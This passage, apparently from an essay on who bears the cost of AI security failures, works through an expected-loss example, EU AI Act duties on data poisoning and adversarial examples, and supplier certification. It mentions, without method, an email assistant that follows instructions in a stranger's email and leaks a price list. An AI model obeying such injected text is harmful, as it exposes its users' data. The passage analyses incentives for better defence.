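As an invented example, suppose *p* is 2%, *L* is £500,000 and *c* is £4,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth having. If the wholesaler expects to bear only 30% of the loss, its expected share is £3,000 and it won't pay for the safeguard. The supplier would pay if it expected to bear the other 70%. But if the contract is vague, the supplier may also expect to bear only 30%, in which case neither buys the safeguard.

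There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI, but one interview shows an attitude that could lead to it. A large information and communications business that housed clients' computers said that what clients ran on them "could be unspeakably awful, but it's not our business". An AI supplier could say the same about the permissions its customers choose.

The law may settle some of these questions. Grosse and colleagues note that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate". They argue that regulation is needed because knowledge of AI security didn't seem to affect how companies set up their systems. But a duty to secure high-risk systems doesn't establish who pays when an ordinary email assistant leaks a price list.

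Customers and insurers can also demand better security, and there are signs that this works for conventional systems. The share of large British businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Some organisations said they needed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, to get affordable insurance. But its five requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware and software updates, so a supplier could meet them all and still sell an AI assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.
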